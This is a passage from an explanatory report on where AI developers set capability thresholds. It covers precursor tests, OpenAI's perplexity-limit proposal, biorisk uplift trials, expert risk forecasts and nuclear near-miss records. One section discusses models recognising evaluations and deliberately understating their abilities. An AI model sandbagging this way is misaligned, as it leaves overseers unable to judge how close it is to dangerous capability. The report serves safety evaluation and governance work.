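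The formula deliberately uses the longest possible wait for the next test, *T*. If models cross the alert at random moments between tests, the average wait is half of *T*. Using that average would allow the alert in the first row to rise from 24 to 31 percent at the faster pace, but safeguards would then be late in some cases.

The elicitation gap is the hardest of the four quantities to know. Google tries to reduce it by testing models with suitable tools and extra computing time, to approximate the systems people will build with them. But it warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more work into that than it does. In that area, it may use its own rate of progress as evidence alongside the tests, which amounts to assuming that *E* is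 close to 1.

### Warning times in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers some evidence on whether precursors give useful warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack from beginning to end. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished the whole attack.

A developer that had set an alert at half the steps would therefore have had warning, but only about one model ahead. An average of 16 steps can also mean very different things. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, the chance of finishing rises much faster than the chance of completing each step.

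| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

On these assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps already succeeds about one time in five, and a small gain in reliability would make it succeed most of the time. But a model that always gets stuck on step 17 would have the same average and never finish. Where attempts stop is therefore more useful for an alert than how far they get on average. If they all stop at the same step, the ability to complete that step is the precursor capability to monitor.

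The pace at which capabilities emerge has been harder to predict than their order. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then outpaced the revised trend.

Such a revision can reveal that a buffer is too small. With the same intervals and elicitation gap as before, a developer that assumed a doubling time of eight months would use the formula to set its alert at 40 percent of the danger level. If capability was actually doubling every 4.7 months, the alert should have been at 28 percent. The model would pass the danger level about two and a half months before the safeguards were ready, and would be 44 percent above it by the time they were. It seems prudent to use a doubling time at the fast end of the plausible range, especially after a trend has been revised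 in the same direction more than once.

### Perplexity as a threshold

A series of precursor capabilities can warn only of dangers that someone has thought of. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds based mainly on how well a model predicts text, and these might also warn of abilities nobody has listed. The argument comes from an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which the company published on 22 November 2026, eight days before the proposal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence of a very large predictor.

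He treats prediction and compression as the same task. A model that gives the next piece of text a probability of one in eight can store it in three bits, and a higher probability takes fewer bits. He measures this with log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over the pieces of an unseen text. Models learn to lower it during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could productively use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not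 be testing for them.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. The proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

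These levels describe what happened at one company, and nobody used them to predict it. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear where. The levels were fitted to a few known cases, as the Sahm rule was, so the real test is whether they hold for the next one.

Perplexity would also have missed a good deal of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi mentioned earlier, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity threshold just beyond GPT-4 might not have fired in that time. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is highly useful, and Cotra of METR called it a natural one to track and set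 limits on.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly such a threshold would go out of date. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the perplexity of the base model underlying each one. He then fitted a straight-line relation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of its results on many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date:

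score = *a* − *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × years

The fit explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model released a year later with the same perplexity would typically score about 7 points higher. The best open models as a whole were improving by 13.3 points a year, so 52 percent of the improvement (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would continue even if perplexity never changed.

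A fixed perplexity threshold would therefore become more lenient every year. To keep it firing at the same level of capability, developers would have to raise the log-perplexity threshold by *c*/*b* each year.

Ivanov is cautious about applying his result to the leading closed models. If companies capped perplexity, they would presumably put more effort into post-training, which might speed up the other half of progress. It is also easier to fit 19 past models closely than to forecast the next one well.

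Log-perplexities from different companies are not directly comparable, because models read text in pieces called tokens and companies divide words into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −log *p* of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.9 would fire for only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit, because they use more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

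Choosing the text to measure perplexity on is harder. Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, objected that OpenAI had used code, and that recent models are trained on more code than earlier ones. Ivanov repeated his analysis with web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the main result hardly changed.

A company could also raise its model's perplexity to avoid crossing a limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still have any level of capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. He would prefer to cap computing power. Davidmanheim agrees that raising perplexity this way would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

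One of the weaknesses Pachocki himself lists, according to Mint's *Explained*, affects where to put a threshold. Text is never completely predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor somewhere above zero, and nobody knows where. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about 15 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but about 44 percent if it is 0.6. A buffer of 0.07 could therefore be comfortable or much too small, and OpenAI's published figures don't show which.

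Perplexity looks better suited to deciding when to test again than to setting the danger level. It can be measured before post-training starts, and it responds to the kind of progress that might bring unexpected capabilities. A developer would still need a second trigger for retesting, such as elapsed time, to catch improvements that leave perplexity unchanged.

### Skipped steps, jumps and hidden abilities

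AI systems may not acquire skills in the same order as people, although the idea of precursors assumes that they do. A burglar needs hand-eye coordination long before learning how locks work, but a language model can explain a lock without it. If a list of "necessary" skills describes only how people learn a job, a model could become dangerous while lacking several of them.

One remedy is to derive precursors from the steps a task requires instead of the order in which people learn skills. For example, anyone attacking a network must gain access to it, whatever they learned first. If several routes lead to the same harm, each needs its own list of precursors, and the alert should fire when a model is close to completing any one list. This method still misses routes that nobody has imagined, as do Google's critical capability levels, which cover only foreseeable ones.

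Another objection is that capability doesn't grow smoothly. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and began getting answers to long-standing questions, one after another. The buffer formula assumes steady doubling, but a developer that tests only finished models sees capability jump from one model to the next.

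The formula can account for this if the size of the steps is known. If each new model is *J* times as capable as the last, and safeguards are in place before anyone uses it, the alert must be at or below *L*/(*EJ*). With a fourfold step and an elicitation gap of 1.5, that is 17 percent of the danger level. If the alert were higher, a model could go from below it to above the danger level in a single release. Testing partly trained versions makes the steps smaller, as does measuring reliability on the individual parts of a task. The figures for the 32-step attack show that steady improvement in each part can look like a sudden jump in the whole.

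A test also stops being useful once every new model scores near 100 percent, because it cannot measure how far any of them is from danger. This happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, and with ExploitBench when OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent. For a precursor, this is partly a sign of success, since it means that the model has that skill and testers should move on to the next one. But replacing a test breaks the record from which a developer estimates the doubling time. Developers can connect the old and new records, much as Spain's epidemiologists did for influenza, by running both tests on the same models before the old one stops being useful.

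The hardest objection to answer is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated and trained, and current methods of auditing their alignment to get worse. A model that holds back would increase the elicitation gap. The formula can account for a larger gap with a lower alert threshold, provided the gap stays constant. But a gap due to deliberate concealment may grow with the ability that the developer is trying to measure, and then no fixed value of *E* is safe.

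Perplexity offers some protection against a model understating its abilities, because measuring it doesn't depend on the model's effort at a task. Testers can also use evidence from outside formal tests, as Google does when it looks at whether its own AI research is speeding up. Acting early is especially important for scheming, because once a model can convincingly understate its abilities, testers can no longer tell from a low score whether it is far from the red line or close to it.

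## Experiments and expert estimates that link capability to harm

A developer that puts an alert threshold some distance below the dangerous level of capability still has to decide where that level is. Precursor tests can't settle this, because they measure what a model can do, not how much harm would follow. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from the amount of risk that a developer or regulator chooses to tolerate. Analysts then map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm and estimate the risk at each level of capability. They set the capability threshold where the estimated risk exceeds the tolerable amount.

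### From a tolerable risk to a test score

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a regulator will let an AI model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Two groups a year try to make the weapon. Without AI, each has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and one laboratory success in ten leads to mass casualties. The yearly risk without AI is therefore about

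2 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

The limit allows this risk to double, so the model may at most double a group's chance of success in the laboratory. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, links scores on a biology test to that chance.

| Test score | Laboratory success multiplied by | Added yearly risk with 2 groups | Added yearly risk with 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 | 0.02 points | 0.10 points |
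| 60 | 1.6 | 0.06 points | 0.30 points |
| 70 | 2.0 | 0.10 points | 0.50 points |
| 80 | 2.4 | 0.14 points | 0.70 points |

For the same model and test, the threshold is a score of 70 if two groups are trying and 40 if ten are. Developers are badly placed to know which threshold is right, because governments hold most of the intelligence about who is trying. A model might also lead more groups to try. If it doubled their number from two to four, that alone would use up the whole allowance, even if the model gave no help in the laboratory.

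The tolerable risk is just as open to argument. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limit should also depend on how many dangers it covers, so a limit for biological weapons alone should be stricter than one that covers all the dangers a model poses. American regulators, for example, used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

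Koessler and colleagues want limits on acceptable risk to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They see an advantage in setting the limit before estimating the risk, since a company that waits for the estimate can call almost any result acceptable. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

### A laboratory trial with novices

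Experiments can test whether a model helps people succeed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. They learned safety rules and how to use language models, but were taught no biology.

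The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the difference means little. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

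The model group appeared to make slightly more partial progress. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When completion rates proved low, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

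In the invented example, a multiple of 1.32 would be tolerable with two groups and too high with ten. The interval includes the limits for both cases and the possibility that models slightly reduced people's performance. That regulator therefore could not determine whether to act, even from the largest trial so far.

The study by Hong and colleagues gives a reason to distrust quick tests, because models that did better than experts on written virology tests helped novices only modestly, if at all. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and the researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

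A trained biologist might spot the errors and get much more from the same model, so a small effect on novices does not imply a small effect on experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that developers fully agree only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people, but OpenAI and Microsoft also have thresholds for help to experts, and Anthropic had one for help to state programs. A developer that relied on Hong and colleagues' result for all of these thresholds would be applying evidence about novices to experts and state programs.

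Even for novices, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the materials and separating the tasks. But participants had only eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's threshold at the time assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year.

The results also aged quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. If capability doubles every four months, the best models became nearly three times as capable in those six months. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

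Researchers could slow this ageing by repeating the same tasks with a new group for each generation of models. They could also report how each model in the trial scored on quick tests. This would link the result to a test score that developers can compare with the scores of later models, so the result would still be useful after the original models were no longer in use.

### How large a multiple is worrying

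A developer can decide before a trial how much uplift (the improvement people get from a model's help) would concern it. Anthropic's model card sets its highest level of concern at a fivefold increase, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for not stating the baseline. A fivefold increase could take performance from 20 to 100 percent or from 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

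A threshold set as a multiple of the control group's success rate also works poorly when that rate is high. If 25 percent of people succeed without a model, the success rate with one can be at most four times as high, so a fivefold threshold will never fire, however capable the model is. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a fivefold threshold would have fired if 33 percent of the people with a model had succeeded.

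Koessler and colleagues recommend limits on the absolute increase in risk. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Converting a fivefold increase in laboratory success into an absolute risk requires estimates of how often people try and what happens when they succeed.

### What experts expect from a given capability

No experiment can safely measure how likely laboratory success is to lead to an epidemic, so researchers ask people to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when experts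 assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

These answers link a test result directly to a risk. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Anyone who accepts the answers and considers that increase too large should set the threshold below the level of that team of virologists.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. A developer that had relied on these forecasts to schedule its safeguards would have introduced them more than five years late.

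The risk estimates also have problems. In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. That is slightly lower than the estimate for a good test score, although the scenario sounds much more dangerous. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards against tricking the models and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, safeguards could remove most of the added risk, but AI developers could not supply all of them.

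*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a more detailed estimate. In its worked case, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With the same probabilities but 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the estimate would fall to 850 added deaths a year.

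Nobody can check such forecasts by waiting for epidemics, because ten years without one would be 97 percent likely at a yearly risk of 0.3 percent and still 86 percent likely at 1.5 percent.

Forecasts of laboratory results are easier to check, and Hong and colleagues' trial provided a rare chance to do so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results.

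| | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the work made the least accurate estimates, though the groups were small and this was only one trial. Experts in the earlier study had expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test, while this panel overestimated how much AI would help a novice. Because these errors were in opposite directions, a developer can't correct expert opinion simply by making every estimate more or less alarming.

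Before hearing the results, the panel put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, whose experts had expected about 1.5 percent once AI matched top virologists, which it had done by the time the panel gave its estimate. The panels were different, and Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, experts may have considered AI matching virologists on a test more dangerous when it was hypothetical than after it had happened.

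The forecasts also varied widely around the median, with the middle half running from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and answers about future trials moved closer together. Some of this agreement may have come from forecasters seeing each other's answers, and agreement reached that way would not make the forecasts more accurate.

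Parry and colleagues then asked what the risk would be if a future trial found much more uplift. The median estimate was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent succeeded without them. It was 1.3 percent if 50 percent succeeded with models, and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did.

These answers are close to a real version of the invented table. If we join them with straight lines, someone who would tolerate an added 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk should set the threshold where 10 percent of novices succeed with a model, while someone who would tolerate a full point could wait until 50 percent do. The lower threshold would be hard to use, because a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling 10 percent from 5 percent, and Hong and colleagues had 153 people in all.

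### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, has tried to estimate every step from capability to harm in cybersecurity. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) started with one step, in which criminals who have broken into a large company must create and install malicious software. They told experts that the criminals would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI.

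The researchers then showed the experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. For each task, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest one their AI model could solve. The experts estimated 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could do the hardest exercises. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

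In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they calculated

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step. Experts estimated how these quantities would change with an AI model's results on Cybench or on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between capability and risk are too complex to map without such judgments. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After a discussion, they gave a second set of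 estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to find the spread of possible losses.

This takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware against a small company, required 50 estimates from each of nine experts. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

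The AI of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the loss from espionage and from ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

Human and simulated experts both estimated probabilities and quantities for the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of some quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

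The estimated loss is the product of four quantities, so if each is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the loss is wrong by a factor of 16. A company that lowered each quantity by a quarter would reduce the estimated loss by 68 percent, and none of the four changes would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a separate assessor, which would make the estimate harder to manipulate.

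The human experts disagreed more about quantities such as damage as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a problem for setting thresholds, because the hardest tasks represent the most capable models. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which step of the estimate they disagree about. In cybersecurity, some of those disagreements may shrink as further attacks provide more evidence, though attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

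### Few frameworks state a tolerable risk

Developers' own frameworks mostly lack the starting point of the chain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

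Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerable risk. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Frontier Model Forum had found the same problem in biology, where developers' thresholds require "significant" or "meaningful" help, and how much help qualifies is a matter of judgment.

SaferAI is not neutral, since it develops the kind of risk estimates that its criteria reward. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had published, so a company would get no credit for a private limit. The scores date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

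Developers can reasonably leave risk estimates out of a binding rule, because the people who produce the estimates say they are not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for a decision. Developers have less reason to leave out the level of risk they would tolerate. They can state what yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack they would accept without a forecast, just as aviation regulators can set a safety limit before they know how safe a new aircraft is.

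A developer could also define its capability threshold by something a trial can measure, such as the share of novices who complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks. Outsiders could then check whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the developer could separately publish the estimates that led it to choose, for example, 10 percent rather than 50.

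## Near-miss records in nuclear power and aviation

Anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has to guess at many of the steps between capability and harm. Reactor accidents are also very rare, but nuclear engineers have an easier task because the failures that could combine to cause one are fairly common. Pumps break, valves stick and storms bring down power lines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent more than forty years calculating how close such near misses came to disaster.

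### From an incident to a probability

The disaster for a nuclear plant is core damage, which happens when the plant can no longer cool its fuel. Companies that run reactors must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor program then estimate the chance that each incident would have led to core damage. They call the more serious incidents precursors, a different sense of the word from the precursor capabilities of AI models.

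The analysts use an event tree, treating whatever actually went wrong as certain and working out the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail too. Suppose a storm cuts a reactor off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is out for maintenance. The other generator fails 2 percent of the time, and if it does, the staff have a 5 percent chance of not restoring power before the fuel overheats. The chance of core damage is

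0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

If both generators had been available, and their failures were independent, the chance would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.00002. The storm is therefore fifty times as dangerous during maintenance. Analysts can calculate this without having observed a meltdown, because regular testing gives plants a long record of how often their generators fail.

A fault can also count when nothing else goes wrong. Suppose a test shows that one of a plant's two generators has been broken for three months. If the plant loses outside power about once in 25 years, the chance of a power loss in those three months was 1 percent. The chance of core damage was then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The analysts record the increase over the one in five million chance if both generators had worked.

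According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an incident generally counts as a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage was at least one in a million, as an important precursor at one in 10,000, and as a significant one at one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. For incidents that shut down the reactor, the threshold for a precursor can be higher. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 had a six in a million chance of leading to core damage, but did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold for such events was 18 in a million. The NRC has adjusted the threshold in this way since 1988 to keep routine shutdowns out of the record.

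To estimate how often accidents happen, analysts add up the chances that each incident would have become an accident, then divide the total by the number of reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Here are three invented incidents at 20 reactors over five years, or 100 reactor-years.

| Incident | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Loss of outside power with one generator under maintenance | 0.001 |
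| Generator broken for three months | 0.00001 |
| Shutdown in which all the emergency cooling pumps fail to start | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.02101 |

Dividing by 100 gives 0.00021 accidents per reactor-year, or one in about 4,800 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the absence of accidents alone, would give an upper bound of 3 percent per reactor-year, about 140 times as high. The extra precision comes from the failure rates in the event trees. If the true chance for the pump incident were ten times lower, the estimate would fall by 86 percent.

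Adding the chances can also overstate the risk, because two incidents can include the same possible accident. A power loss counts partly because the generator might have failed at the same time, and a broken generator counts partly because the power might have failed before it was repaired. Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations, warned of such double counting in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (1998). For this and other reasons, the NRC used the totals mainly to look for trends.

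### The first study and its critics

The program began in June 1979, less than three months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The year before, a committee had recommended that the NRC make more use of operating experience in estimating risk. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and examined 529 in detail. They found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant.

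The 1982 report *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979* estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The United States had about 70 power reactors at the time, so this implied an accident every three to eight years.

Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged, accounted for about half the estimate. The other large contributions came from an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 and a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage at 30 percent for Rancho Seco and 40 percent for Browns Ferry.

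The estimate was controversial because it was so high. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which calculated risk mostly from models of plants and the failure rates of their parts, had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Severe core damage is a broader category than core melt, but that is unlikely to explain a 30- to 90-fold difference.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, wrote a detailed critique. The company that employed Minarick and Kukielka also asked a separate team of its own staff to review the study and the comments on it. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, discuss several objections:

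- Incident reports were incomplete, and different ways of screening them would have produced a different list.
- The event trees were largely generic, although plants differed in design and operation.
- The study gave no margins of error for its numbers.
- Plants fix faults after incidents, so failure rates from the 1970s may not apply to equipment that has since changed.

Some of the failure rates were also guesses. For systems that a test had found broken, Minarick and Kukielka assumed a 90 percent chance of repair if staff could easily fix the fault from the control room, and 50 percent if someone had to go to the equipment. Moving a fault from the first group to the second therefore raises the assumed chance that it goes unrepaired fivefold, from 10 to 50 percent.

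Basin and colleagues thought the method was reasonable for ranking incidents because it put the ones everybody worried about near the top. They advised against treating the overall frequency as an absolute estimate or using it to predict the future. The original report was nearly as cautious. In its preface, William Cottrell, who directed the center that produced it, wrote that the estimate might be two to three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high.

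Later experience has been much better than the estimate. No American power reactor has had severe core damage since Three Mile Island, a record of at least 4,000 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors over more than 40 years). Even at the lower figure, there would be about seven accidents expected in that time, and the chance of having none would be about one in 900.

This does not prove that the estimate was wrong for the 1970s, because plants changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. Cottrell expected those changes to reduce the risk substantially, and nobody can observe how the old plants would have performed without them.

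The absence of accidents can't confirm the newer, lower estimates either. Travers reported an average of 1.3 per 100,000 reactor-years for 1992 to 1997. By the rule of three, showing that the true rate was no higher would take about 230,000 reactor-years without an accident.

### Davis-Besse and the recent record

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors also found that debris might clog an emergency cooling system and that some of the pumps might fail when needed. Analysts estimated that these faults together created a 0.6 percent chance of core damage.

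Warning signs had appeared for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning was needed. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, thought reddish-brown deposits came from corrosion in the coolers themselves. It later acknowledged that staff had noticed each problem but had not understood what the problems meant together.

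The NRC could calculate the danger only after someone had found the cavity. A near-miss record contains only the near misses people notice, so its totals may omit faults that are still developing.

Another incident at Davis-Besse shows how useful such a record can be when someone acts on it. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve there opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the loss of cooling water damaged the core. The NRC now estimates that the 1977 incident had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, just enough to count as significant. Nobody had calculated this before Three Mile Island, because the program did not yet exist.

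Precursors have since become less common. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Problems with emergency diesel generators, however, led to 16 precursors in three years, matching the highest number on record. The annual risk from all precursors showed no significant trend over the decade.

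Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 percent of that decade's risk, and the other 72 precursors for about 35 percent. Halving the number of those 72 would therefore have reduced the total risk by less than a fifth. Anyone using near misses to judge whether a threshold is in the right place should consider their severity as well as their number.

### Close approaches near Reagan National Airport

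On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, soon found that aircraft had been coming close to each other there for years.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report in March 2025 counted 944,179 commercial flights arriving at or leaving Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

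The wider count includes many encounters that were probably harmless, since aircraft near a busy airport often pass within a mile of each other while their pilots keep each other in sight. The 85 closest cases are more worrying, but they aren't enough to determine the risk of collision. With no collisions in 85 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 3.5 percent per case. At 26 such cases a year, this would allow nearly one collision a year, but the same record is compatible with one in several centuries.

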